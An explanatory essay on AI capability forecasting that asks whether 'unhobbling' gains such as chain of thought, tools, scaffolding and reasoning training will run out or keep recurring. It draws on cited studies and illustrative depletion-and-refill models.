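# Is unhobbling a one-time stock of gains or a recurring source of AI progress?

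## What is unhobbling, and what would it mean for it to run out?

Unhobbling is the removal of a limitation, usually called a handicap, that keeps an AI model from using ability it already has, or nearly has. The standard example comes from mathematics. Until about 2022, people mostly asked language models to answer problems immediately, and the models did badly on hard ones. When researchers prompted the same models to write out their working first, the models got many more answers right without being made larger or taught any new mathematics. Removing a handicap tends to cost little compared with training a larger model, so a forecaster who counts only the growth of computing power can miss a good part of AI progress.

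Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, popularized the word in June 2024 with *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He extended three trends, in computing power, algorithms and unhobbling, to argue that AI systems could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. People disagree about whether the unhobbling trend can be extended this way. On the finite-stock view, it will stop because models have few removable handicaps and developers will soon have dealt with them. The recurring-source view holds that the trend can continue because better models keep revealing new removable handicaps.

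### How developers build a model

Developers start training a large model with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of text. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The resulting base model contains a great deal of knowledge, but it tends to continue a text when a user wants an answer.

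Post-training is all the training that comes afterwards. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards the model for answers that people prefer. Reasoning training rewards it for solving problems whose answers a computer can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. This teaches the model to write out a long chain of thought, the steps between question and answer. Longer chains take more computation every time somebody uses the model, and inference scaling means using more of that computation to get better answers. Developers also wrap models in a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, a memory and a loop in which it can plan, act and check the outcome. A model that pursues a goal through such a loop is an agent.

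Earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when models are used. Unhobbling happens in these later stages, so whether it can last now affects a larger share of AI progress than it did when Aschenbrenner wrote.

### Aschenbrenner's two lists

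Aschenbrenner defined unhobbling as algorithmic improvement, other than training better base models, that brings out abilities a model already has in some latent form, often at a fraction of the cost of pretraining. He gave six examples from the few years up to mid-2024.

| Method | What changed | Aschenbrenner's evidence of its size |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback | Models began to answer the user instead of continuing the text | Human raters liked a small model with this training as much as a model over 100 times larger without it |
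| Chain of thought | Models wrote out their working | Worth more than ten times the computation on mathematics and reasoning problems |
| Scaffolding | Models planned, proposed several solutions and criticised them | On SWE-Bench, a set of real software-engineering tasks, GPT-4 alone solved about 2%, and the Devin agent scaffold raised that to 14–23% |
| Tools | ChatGPT gained a web browser and the means to run code | No figure |
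| Context length | The text a model can take in at once rose from about 2,000 tokens (word fragments) in GPT-3 to over a million in Gemini 1.5 Pro | Given a dictionary and a grammar, Gemini 1.5 Pro learned to translate into a language with fewer than 200 speakers |
| Post-training improvements | OpenAI kept improving GPT-4 after its release | From about 50% to 72% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from about 40% to 50% on GPQA, a set of PhD-level science questions |

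The cleanest evidence he cited comes from a comparison that held the base model fixed, so the gains all arose after pretraining. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested GPT-4 on a set of tasks for agents. The base model completed 5% of them, the version OpenAI released completed 20%, and better post-training, tools and scaffolding later raised the figure to nearly 40%.

Context length is an odd fit for the list. A model cannot read a million tokens until engineers change how it stores and processes them, so it is a stretch to call that an ability the model already had. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, puts the methods that made long contexts practical in a separate category from human-feedback training, reasoning and tools.

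Aschenbrenner then named five handicaps that he thought remained in mid-2024. Models had no long-term memory, could not use a computer the way a person does, did little thinking before they answered, could manage only short exchanges rather than work on something for a day or a week, and were not tailored to a particular user or company. Developers have since worked on all five, with uneven success.

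He made a rough estimate of how much the lack of thinking time held models back. A 2024 model could make coherent use of hundreds of tokens of reasoning, which he equated with a few minutes of human thought. Millions of tokens would correspond to months, so four orders of magnitude (factors of ten, or OOMs) were unused. In the board game Hex, a 2021 experiment had found that about 1.2 OOMs more computation during play could replace 1 OOM of training. If language models behaved similarly, he reasoned, four OOMs of thinking would be worth about three of pretraining, very roughly the gap between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The estimate depends heavily on that assumption, but it explains why he expected so much from a single item on the list.

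### What a method is worth

Forecasters want to measure unhobbling in the same unit as other sources of AI progress, usually effective compute. Effective compute is the computation used in training multiplied by the efficiency gain from better software. Anson Ho of the research institute Epoch AI explains the idea in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) with a curve of capability against training computation. Better software moves the curve to the left, so a model reaches the same capability with less computation. If it needs a third as much, a training run of a given size does what a run three times larger used to do. Aschenbrenner estimated that computation grows by about 0.5 OOMs a year, or roughly threefold, and algorithmic efficiency by another 0.5, so effective compute grows by about 1 OOM a year. He left unhobbling out of this sum because he found it hard to quantify,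 though he judged its contribution to be of roughly similar size.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, had already proposed a way to measure single methods, called the compute-equivalent gain. They take a model trained with computation *C* and score it with and without the method. Then they estimate the computation *C′* that a model without the method would have needed to reach the higher score. The gain is *C′/C*. Toolformer, for instance, is a small model trained to call a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times more computation to train, so the gain on those tests was above 20. Most of the methods in the survey had gains above 5, and the extra training typically cost under 1% as much as the original run.

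A gain of 20 does not make a model as good as one 20 times larger, however, because the larger model would be better at nearly everything, while Toolformer was better where a calculator or a search engine helps. The gain can also vary widely by task. Davidson and colleagues estimated that human-feedback training gave a gain of more than 3,900 for following instructions but none on many other language tests. They worked from other people's published results rather than their own experiments. There is still no good estimate of the total gain from unhobbling. Ho notes that existing estimates of software progress do not fully capture post-training, because companies publish too little about the computation they spend on it.

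Time horizons measure progress without converting it into computation. A model's 50% time horizon, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced in early 2025, is the length of task, in the time a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR's researchers time people on a set of tasks, run each model about eight times on each task, and fit a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. In the original data, the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. METR (2026) has since enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* points out that METR runs most models inside a scaffold, so the trend already includes past unhobbling. Anyone who extends the trend assumes that unhobbling will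 keep contributing or that something else will make up the difference.

### Three meanings of "one-time gain"

People who call unhobbling a one-time gain may mean any of three things.

People who call unhobbling a one-time gain may mean that developers can introduce each method only once, which is nearly trivial. Once a model writes out its reasoning, developers can't get the same gain by introducing that method again. The same is true of most inventions, and it is no reason to expect a field to slow down.

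They may mean that the list of methods is finite. Aschenbrenner thought this was likely. But a finite list can be long, and if it lasts until 2050, its end won't affect a forecast that stops in 2030.

Or they may mean that new methods will arrive more slowly within the period of the forecast. This is the claim that matters, because the forecast depends on how many methods arrive in that period, whether or not the supply is finite. Suppose that effective compute grows by 1 OOM a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated, and that developers also find one new method a year, each worth 0.5 OOMs. The figures for new methods are invented, but they fit his judgement that unhobbling had mattered about as much as the other trends. If the supply of methods is endless, the total after five years is 5 + 2.5 = 7.5 OOMs. With exactly twenty methods left, the total is also 7.5, because the supply lasts until year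 twenty. With two methods left, it is 6. The total is also 6 if the supply is endless but each method takes twice as long to find as the one before, because the methods then arrive in years one, three, seven and fifteen, and only two of them fall within the five years.

In the same example, a single method worth 0.5 OOMs raises the whole later path by 0.5 OOMs without changing its slope. With growth at 1 OOM a year, the only effect is that every later milestone comes half a year sooner. A new method of that size every year raises the growth rate itself to 1.5 OOMs a year, and on a chart with a few noisy points, nobody could tell the yearly jumps from a smooth line. When the methods stop, models keep what they have gained, but growth drops back to 1 OOM a year. In this example, then, progress would be a third slower if unhobbling ran out, and it would stop only if nothing else were growing.

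One complication is that some methods help more as models grow. Ho describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older design it replaced. The Transformer's efficiency advantage was 6.3-fold in training runs of about 10^15 operations and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Developers made that switch once, but its benefit grows as they scale up. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how this could mislead forecasters. If the advantage grew tenfold between the model sizes of 2018 and those of 2025, a common way of measuring progress would show seven years of steady algorithmic improvement, even if nobody had improved an algorithm in that time. Some unhobbling methods may behave the same way, since Davidson and colleagues observe that chain-of-thought prompting typically helps larger models more. Such a method changes the growth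 rate for as long as scaling continues, so a forecaster should track the OOMs that unhobbling adds each year, not just the number of inventions.

### Handicap or missing ability?

All this assumes that one can tell a handicap from a lack of ability, and often one can't. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, what shows on a given occasion. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists prompt wording, context length and limits on the form of the answer among the things that can hide a model's competence. The distinction is sound but can be hard to apply, as shown by a dispute that Millière and Rathkopf discuss in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024). Webb and colleagues had found that language models match or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then shuffled the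 alphabet, saw the scores drop, and concluded that the models have no general ability at analogy. Webb's group answered that the shuffled puzzles require counting, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. On their view, Python would remove a handicap, whereas on Lewis and Mitchell's it would substitute for an ability the models lack.

*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that training on only 1,000 worked examples brought a model up to the level of o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, and explains that pretraining had already supplied the ability to reason. On this account, post-training can never bring out what pretraining did not put in. The inference is persuasive for a thousand examples, which seem too few to teach a model to reason, but much weaker for reinforcement learning on a vast number of problems, which might well build new abilities.

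Some items on Aschenbrenner's own list are hard to classify as either removing a handicap or adding an ability. In his main text, he wrote that models had most of the raw ability for long projects and needed only a few extra skills. In a footnote, he conceded that those skills would take a new kind of training, since the internet holds very few records of a person's complete reasoning over a month of work. Memory raises the same problem. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model that keeps nothing from one day to the next cannot finish a month-long project however it tries, so by that definition it lacks an ability, though Aschenbrenner called this a handicap.

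It may be better to treat capability as a matter of degree than as something a model either has or lacks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) treats it as the probability that a model solves a task within a given budget of computation. That probability is practically zero for some tasks, above a threshold of reliability for others, and somewhere in between for many. Unhobbling then means raising a probability that was already above zero, and how far above zero it must have been is a matter of convention.

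Whether unhobbling is a one-time stock of gains depends partly on how the term is defined. If only changes outside the trained model count (prompts, tools, scaffolds), the list of methods looks fairly short, which initially favors the finite-stock view. If all post-training and learning after deployment also count, then almost every advance short of a bigger pretraining run is unhobbling, and it is hard to see how it could ever run out. A usable middle definition counts a change if it is cheap relative to training a bigger model and the model could nearly do the thing before. Under that definition, though, a method's classification can change. If developers came to spend as much on reasoning training as on pretraining, its further gains would no longer count as unhobbling, even though the method had stayed the same.

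## Why might unhobbling be a fixed stock of gains?

Aschenbrenner, who did the most to popularize unhobbling, also expected it to run out. In "It's this decade or bust", an addendum to the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argued that AI progress in the 2020s draws on one-time gains.

He had been sceptical of short timelines because it seemed self-important to think that the current decade was special. He changed his mind when he spread his uncertainty over orders of magnitude (OOMs) of effective compute instead of over years. He estimated that developers would get through more than ten OOMs in this decade, compared with 1 to 1.5 OOMs a decade under Moore's law at its best. If nobody knows how many OOMs human-level AI requires, a large share of the probability belongs in the decade that covers the most of them.

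The 2020s cover so many orders of magnitude because several things are growing at once that can't keep growing this fast. Aschenbrenner expected the largest computing clusters to cost between $100 billion and $1 trillion by 2030, which is about as much as businesses or the economy could bear. After that, spending could grow only as fast as GDP, about 2% a year, so a tenfold increase would take 116 years. Chips have improved faster than Moore's law because designers specialised them for AI, and those gains will end when the chips are fully specialised. He expected progress in algorithms to slow without reaching a hard limit, since most of the strongest technical people would already be working on them. In the same discussion of algorithms, he added in parentheses that unhobblings are "likely finite".

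He gives no argument for the parenthesis, and it needs one because unhobbling has no visible limit, unlike part of the gain in chips. That part came from storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 64, which is three halvings, and three more would leave a single bit.

A finite stock of gains is compatible with very fast progress. Developers who quickly use up a limited stock get large gains while it lasts, and Aschenbrenner's forecast ran only to the end of 2027.

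The missing argument is roughly that unhobbling only releases ability a model already has, that any given model has a limited amount of it, and that developers go for the largest and easiest gains first. Each year's gains would then be smaller than the last, unless something adds to the stock. Most of the dispute is about whether the amount is limited.

### Is latent ability a ceiling?

Latent ability can be tested on problems with checkable answers, although critics of Aschenbrenner complain that the idea lets him blame any failure on a handicap nobody has removed yet. To test it, researchers let a base model attempt each problem many times and record its pass@k, the share of problems on which at least one of *k* attempts is correct. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 independent attempts. Training that raises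 the 1% to 60% is very useful, since nobody wants to sort through 256 answers, but it only makes the model reliable at something it could already do occasionally.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to open models before and after reasoning training. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them on every benchmark. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each. Lucky guesses don't explain the result, because when the researchers checked 25 of the hardest grade-school problems the base model had solved, they found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that reasoning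 training had made the models more reliable on a somewhat narrower range of problems, and that the base model set the upper bound on what they could solve.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) supports the same conclusion with a method that requires no training. The method takes an answer from the base model, repeatedly regenerates parts of it, and favors versions to which the model assigns high probability. It uses more computation per answer, but it nearly matched reasoning training on the kind of task used in that training and sometimes beat it on other kinds.

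In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) identified the internal features that a short run of reasoning training had strengthened in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Most of these features had to do with layout, such as breaks between steps and the markers around a final answer. When they strengthened the same features by hand in the model as it was before that training, its score for correct answers in the required format rose from 5% to 19%, about the same as the trained model's 17.5%. Its accuracy changed much less when format was ignored. For a related model, they found 29 grade-school problems that the base version got wrong and the trained version got right. The base version solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each.

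These experiments did find a ceiling, but they used small models and modest amounts of training, and the ceiling may not be fixed. When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps, accuracy regardless of format rose from 30% to 41%, which they consider a modest gain in reasoning itself. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that prolonged training raised another 1.5-billion-parameter model's results by 15% in mathematics and 55% in logic puzzles. Without pass@k curves, gains like these don't settle whether the ceiling moved, because ordinary reasoning training also raises single-attempt scores.

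*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, starting with an explanation of why the ceiling exists. In a common form of reasoning training, the model makes a group of attempts at a problem and gets a reward *r* of 1 for each correct attempt and 0 for each wrong one. The training signal for an attempt is (*r* − *r̄*)/(*σ* + *ε*), where *r̄* is the group's average reward, *σ* is its standard deviation and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, *r* and *r̄* are both 0, so the signal is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problems that are beyond its reach.

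Their remedy is to train the model on a few worked solutions from a teacher. In each round, they use pass@k to find ten problems that the model solves only after many attempts and ten that it narrowly fails to solve in 256. The model trains on the teacher's solutions to these twenty problems, and reasoning training then consolidates what it has learned. After three rounds, pass@256 on competition mathematics had risen by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, across five models, whereas ordinary reasoning training lowered it by half a point.

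This does raise the ceiling, but by adding ability from a teacher. Davidson and colleagues pointed out that fine-tuning on a larger model's answers can't improve the largest models, because no larger model exists to teach them. Human experts could write the solutions instead, but that would cost money. A defender of the finite-stock view can fairly reply that adding knowledge from a teacher is training, and that it doesn't show how much unused ability the model already had.

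Chain of thought creates a deeper problem for the ceiling argument, because what a model can do depends on how long it may work. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer of fixed depth and limited numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems if it must answer at once. That class excludes even deciding whether a long string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. If the model may write out *T* intermediate steps, a transformer of the same kind can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* logic gates can. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a chain growing with the logarithm of the problem's size adds little power, while one growing in proportion to the problem's size adds much more on sequential problems.

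Actual models show something similar. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites tests in which the success rate of Codex, an early programming model, fell by a factor of two to three with each operation added to a chain of string manipulations.

The proofs concern what some transformer could compute with the right parameters, and a particular trained model may fall well short of that. Still, they undermine the idea that latent ability is a fixed quantity inside the model. A model with a scratchpad is in effect a more powerful machine than the same model without one, and its power grows with the length of the scratchpad. Pass@k similarly rises with the number of attempts, and Yue and colleagues concede that with an astronomical number of them even random text would contain a correct solution. A ceiling on latent ability is therefore only meaningful for a given amount of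 computation. Developers can raise the ceiling by using more computation on every answer, though past some point they are just buying more computation, and it is a stretch to call that removing a handicap.

A narrower claim is that unhobbling can release only a limited amount of latent ability from a given base model used within a given budget. This is plausible and fairly well supported. It doesn't follow that the whole field has a limited amount, because developers keep training new base models, and each may have latent ability of its own.

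### The aids of a human worker

Another argument for a short list is that Aschenbrenner explained nearly every handicap by comparison with a human worker. Someone who had to answer a hard mathematics question with the first thing that came to mind would do badly, and so would someone without a calculator or a computer. A gifted new employee isn't much use five minutes into the job, before reading the company's documents or meeting the team. A scientist who could think about a problem for only five minutes would make no breakthroughs.

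He used the comparisons to argue that much was left to gain, but they can equally support the view that the gains will soon run out. A human professional has notes, time, tools, background on the job and colleagues to consult. It is hard to add much to that list, and a professional who has everything on it is limited only by ability. By analogy, once a model has all of these, anything it still can't do must be beyond its ability, and only a better model will help.

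The argument has some force for tools. Early methods taught models to use a calculator or a search engine one at a time, and Aschenbrenner expected computer use to replace this approach in a single step. A model that can operate a computer as a person does can use nearly any software, so adding another tool stops being a source of new methods.

But the list is short partly because its entries are broad. "Tools" covers everything from a pocket calculator to a laboratory, and developers can improve a model's use of them for years without adding an entry. Davidson and colleagues give an example of successive gains within one category, "checking your work". In 2021 researchers trained a second model, a verifier, to predict which solutions to a mathematics problem had correct final answers, and used it to pick the best of many. Two years later another group trained a verifier on human judgements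 of each step, which gave a further gain equivalent to about eight times more training computation.

There is also no reason to limit machines to what helps people. A person can't attempt a problem a million times, each time with no memory of the earlier attempts, and then submit only the best solutions. AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, did something close to this by generating many candidate programs and filtering them. Davidson and colleagues calculate that a version with 300 million parameters and a million candidates beat a version that took about 100 times more computation to train but generated only a thousand candidates.

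Time may be another aid that machines can use better than people. *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, an essay on gwern.net, considers a fictional room where a year passes inside during one day outside. A human scientist would gain less from such a room than one might expect, because some parts of the work can't be sped up. The essay suggests that an AI running at high speed would avoid most of these disadvantages or could work around them. This thought experiment doesn't show how large the gain would be, but it weakens the assumption that extra time is worth the same to a model as to a person.

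Generating more candidate answers is not enough to make unhobbling a recurring source of progress. Generating a thousand times more candidates requires roughly a thousand times more computation, and the method works only when there is a way to identify the good ones. Davidson and colleagues list two simple versions of it among the methods that might be "one time gains": submitting the most common answer and submitting the highest-scoring one. These are such obvious ways to choose among answers that much better ones may not exist.

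The human list therefore doesn't set a reliable upper limit on unhobbling. It covers the handicaps that anybody could have named in 2024 well, and those will probably run out, since developers could name them too. But such a list tends to look short whether or not other handicaps exist, because it leaves out the ones nobody has noticed.

### How a finite stock runs down

A simple model shows what the finite-stock view would mean for the pace of progress. Let *S* be the remaining unhobbling gains, in OOMs, and suppose that developers capture a fraction *h* of the remainder each year. The gain in year *t* is then *hS*(1 − *h*)^(*t* − 1). Suppose that *S* = 4 and *h* = 0.4, and that computing power and ordinary algorithmic progress together add 1 OOM a year, as Aschenbrenner estimated. The values of *S* and *h* are illustrative, since nobody has measured either.

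| Year | OOMs left at the start | Gain from unhobbling | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 2.40 | 0.96 | 1.96 |
| 3 | 1.44 | 0.58 | 1.58 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.35 | 1.35 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 1.21 |

Growth falls by more than half in four years, even though everything except unhobbling continues as before. Total progress over the five years is 8.7 OOMs. A straight-line extrapolation from the first year would give 13, which is too high by over four OOMs, more than the whole stock. More than three-quarters of the stock is used up by the end of year three, so someone who believed this model at the start would forecast a burst of progress followed by a long slowdown, much as Aschenbrenner did.

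The harvest is proportional to what remains because each new method has less left to fix. The model treats *h* as constant, but developers keep spending more on research. If the stock is finite, the extra effort brings gains forward and leaves less for later. Research might also get harder as the obvious ideas run out, and *h* would then fall over time, which is a separate reason for a slowdown.

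If *h* is 0.1, the same stock of 4 OOMs gives 0.4 OOMs in the first year and 0.26 in the fifth, which most forecasters would call a steady trend. Progress slows sharply only if the stock is small and developers are using it up quickly.

Early data also aren't enough to tell whether the stock is small and harvested quickly or large and harvested slowly. The first year's gain is *h* times *S*, so a gain of 1.6 OOMs fits both a stock of 4 OOMs with a harvest of 40% and a stock of 40 OOMs with a harvest of 4%. In the fifth year, the small stock gives 0.21 OOMs and the large one 1.36. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs several years of good measurements or an independent estimate of the stock. The model also has no inflow. The recurring-source view in effect adds one, since it holds that better AI models bring new handicaps that refill the stock.

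### Can anyone count the stock in OOMs?

The discussion so far measures unhobbling in OOMs, and some critics of Aschenbrenner reject that. An OOM of computation is clear because one can count the operations in a training run. They object that his charts use the same unit for computation, better algorithms and the resulting capability, so it is unclear what is growing tenfold. They also doubt that unhobbling compounds. Chain of thought and scaffolds do make models better, but gaining a constant number of OOMs a year means multiplying by the same factor every year, and the success of a few tricks doesn't show that new ones will keep doing that.

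Researchers can answer the complaint about units by estimating the compute-equivalent gain from benchmark scores. But, as with human-feedback training, the estimate depends heavily on the benchmark. Minerva is a version of Google's PaLM model that its developers trained further on carefully cleaned scientific text. At test time, it also produced many answers and submitted the most common one. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the combined gain from these two methods was a factor of 1.2 million (about six OOMs) on MATH, but only 12 (about one OOM) on a set of multiple-choice science questions.

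Davidson and colleagues consider some of these figures implausibly high, which they attribute to their assumption that scores rise linearly with the logarithm of computation. A very high figure may also mean only that extra computation barely raises scores on that benchmark. Where no model could do the task without the method, as with browsing the web, the gain has no meaningful numerical value. So the reply works for a given method on a given benchmark, but it doesn't justify one number for unhobbling as a whole. This weakens both sides equally, because a claim that 4 OOMs remain has the same problem with units as a claim that 1 OOM will arrive every year.

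Gains from different methods may not fully compound, which favors the finite-stock view. If two methods each give a tenfold gain and don't overlap, together they give a hundredfold gain. Davidson and colleagues suspect that several methods aimed at the same task are worth much less than the product of their separate gains, though they found too few studies to check. The AlphaCode paper reports results from adding six methods one after another to a model with a billion parameters. The share of problems solved started at 6.7% and was 6.8% after three additions. The next two raised it to 10.6% and then 12.4%, and the last left it at 12.2%, so two of the six methods produced nearly all the improvement. Anyone who estimates the remaining stock by listing methods and combining their separate gains will probably get too large a number.

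Results from Yue and colleagues give a rough measure of the stock for reasoning problems without using OOMs. They compared the trained model's score on a single attempt with the base model's score over 256 attempts. The difference, in percentage points, is ability that the base model had but that training had not yet made reliable. It was large, and about the same size, for all six training methods they tested. By this measure, the developers of those models still had plenty to gain in 2025, but switching between existing methods would have achieved little of that gain.

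## Why might each advance expose new handicaps?

On the recurring-source view, a better model can take on work that earlier models couldn't attempt, and that work exposes handicaps that didn't matter before.

In 2019, OpenAI's GPT-2 could barely count to five, and its summaries of articles were only slightly better than three sentences picked at random. A mouse and keyboard, a memory of last week's work or an hour to think would not have helped it. Lacking these things became a handicap only when models were good enough to benefit from them.

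Aschenbrenner's account in *Situational Awareness* partly fits this. He expected the step from chatbots to agents to require base models somewhat better than GPT-4, though perhaps not much better. He also expected computer use to arrive with multimodal models, which take in images as well as text. That makes sense, since a model that works from a picture of the screen has to see a button before it can click it. In his calculations, though, he treats unhobbling as a separate trend that adds to the others.

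### Substitutes or complements?

Economists call two goods substitutes if more of one makes up for less of the other, as with butter and margarine. They call them complements if each makes the other more useful, as with cars and petrol. Aschenbrenner treats scaling and unhobbling as substitutes when he counts OOMs, because an OOM from either adds the same amount to the total.

The best argument for the recurring-source view is that unhobbling and larger pretraining runs are complements. A bigger run gives a model new abilities, but developers have to do new research to bring them out. If they reuse the methods that suited the previous model, much of the improvement stays hidden, and the bigger run looks like a poor investment even though the model is better.

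Benchmarks can hide a new model's gains. MMLU, a broad set of exam questions from 2020, was meant to last, but within about three years GPT-4 and Gemini scored around 90% on it, leaving only about ten points to gain. An exam also shows little of a model's new ability to run errands on a website, and nobody can measure that ability until someone builds the interface for it. Returns to scaling therefore seem to decline between training the model and unhobbling it.

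Something like this may have happened in late 2024, when news outlets reported that the largest new models at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had improved less than the companies had hoped. The same companies were working hard on reasoning training and computer use. Newport argues in *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?* that the industry turned to improving existing models through post-training when pretraining stopped producing much more powerful ones. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was more optimistic in a passage quoted by Willison (2024). He accepted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks, but argued that scaling was continuing, perhaps faster than before, if one also counted the computation used when people run a model.

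If scaling and unhobbling are complements, Newport has cause and effect backwards. In that case, scaling looked disappointing because unhobbling had not caught up, and companies worked on reasoning and computer use to get the full value from their bigger models.

Another explanation fits the same evidence. If the training data contain too little writing that rewards greater intelligence, a larger model might get better at predicting text mainly by memorizing obscure facts. Its prediction error would keep falling at the expected rate, as it would if the model had hidden abilities, but unhobbling would have no such abilities to bring out. The disappointing results of 2024 don't show which explanation is right.

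A better test is whether the same method helps a stronger model more. The answer seems to depend on the method. Chain-of-thought prompting typically helps larger models more, which suggests that it complements scaling. But in the cases of Toolformer and the board game Hex, unhobbling substituted for scaling.

### The weakest link

Improving one ability can create handicaps elsewhere, for example if a long project needs reasoning, reliability and memory, and the worst of the three determines how well a model does.

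| Stage | Reasoning | Reliability | Memory | Performance (lowest score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Developers improve memory | 6 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Developers improve reliability | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Scaling improves reasoning | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the second row, memory improves by three points, but performance rises by only one because reliability now holds the model back. In the last row, scaling adds two points of reasoning without changing performance. Memory and reliability are as good as they were before scaling, when they were no handicap, but each is now two points short of what the model's reasoning could support.

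The order in which developers apply methods also affects how much each one appears to help. If they had improved reliability first, they would have measured no gain, but the same improvement adds two points after they fix memory. A company that tests methods one at a time could therefore discard one it will need later.

In practice, though, strength in one ability can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a model that reasons well but has a poor memory can reread its files. In a milder version of the example, performance is the cube root of the three scores multiplied together, so it starts at 4.2. Three more points of reasoning would raise it to 4.8, and three more points of memory would raise it to 5.2, so scaling still helps, but fixing the weakest ability helps more.

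It is also possible that better models only reveal handicaps that were there all along. *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5*, an August 2025 essay, compares AI to the films shown each year at SIGGRAPH, a computer graphics conference. One year, an adventurer in flickering torchlight looked wonderfully real. The next year, once there was a new method for simulating hair, the same adventurer's hair looked cartoonish. The essay suggests that people are similarly too impressed by each new AI model to notice what it lacks until a better one appears.

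This explains well why lists of handicaps tend to be too short, but it doesn't show that the supply is endless. The hair had been wrong from the start, and computer graphics is finished once nobody can tell its pictures from photographs. Someone who thinks the stock is finite could accept the analogy and conclude only that the stock is larger than it looks. The stock refills only if better models need things that weaker ones did not, as in the last row of the table.

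Longer tasks are the most plausible source of such needs. According to the same essay, projects keep requiring new skills as they get longer, unlike assembling bookshelves, where somebody who can assemble ten can assemble twenty. A programmer with two months might spend the first two weeks trying out several designs or taking a course in an unfamiliar technique, which might make no sense in a one-month project.

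Others expect the required skills to level off, so that a model able to manage a one-month project is nearly ready for a two-month one. If so, far fewer new handicaps would appear from around that point, and unhobbling would bring fewer further gains. The essay argues against this from its author's experience of software projects, which is relevant but not a measurement.

Methods can also stop working as tasks get longer. By the essay's estimate, reasoning training yields roughly one bit of information per attempt, success or failure. That was enough when models could work for only a few minutes. If each attempt is a month-long project, the model learns about one bit a month, and developers will probably need another way to teach it.

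### A stock that refills

The depletion model, in which a finite stock runs down, needs only one change to represent this. Keep *S* for the remaining stock and *h* for the yearly harvest rate. Let *g* be the progress from computing power and ordinary algorithms in OOMs a year, and let each OOM of that progress add *r* OOMs of new removable handicaps. The next year's stock is then

*S*(next year) = (1 − *h*)*S* + *rg*.

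This example starts from the same values as before (*S* = 4, *h* = 0.4 and *g* = 1) and sets *r* = 1, so every OOM of other progress makes another OOM of unhobbling available. All these values are illustrative.

| Year | OOMs left at the start | Gain with refill | Gain without refill | Total growth with refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 1.60 | 1.60 | 2.60 |
| 2 | 3.40 | 1.36 | 0.96 | 2.36 |
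| 3 | 3.04 | 1.22 | 0.58 | 2.22 |
| 4 | 2.82 | 1.13 | 0.35 | 2.13 |
| 5 | 2.69 | 1.08 | 0.21 | 2.08 |

The first year is identical in both models, so a forecaster who has seen only that year can't choose between them. By the fifth year, total growth is 2.08 OOMs with refill and 1.21 without. Over the five years, progress totals 11.4 OOMs with refill and 8.7 without, a difference of about 500-fold in effective compute.

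Even with refill, a straight line drawn from the first year predicts 13 OOMs, which is too high because that year includes gains from a backlog that developers are running down. Someone who holds the recurring-source view should therefore still expect some slowdown if unhobbling began with a large backlog.

In the long run, the yearly gain settles at *rg*, which is 1 OOM here, regardless of the harvest rate *h*. If developers captured 80% of the stock each year instead of 40%, they would reach that rate sooner and carry a smaller backlog. More research effort can bring gains forward, but in this model only more refill or faster progress elsewhere can raise the long-run rate.

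The size of *r* therefore matters more than whether there is any refill. With *r* = 0.25, new handicaps keep appearing forever, so the recurring-source view is correct in that sense. But the gain in year five is only 0.42 OOMs, and total growth is 1.42 OOMs, much closer to the depletion model than to the model with full refill. Evidence that better models reveal some new handicaps is not enough to show that the trend will continue at its old rate.

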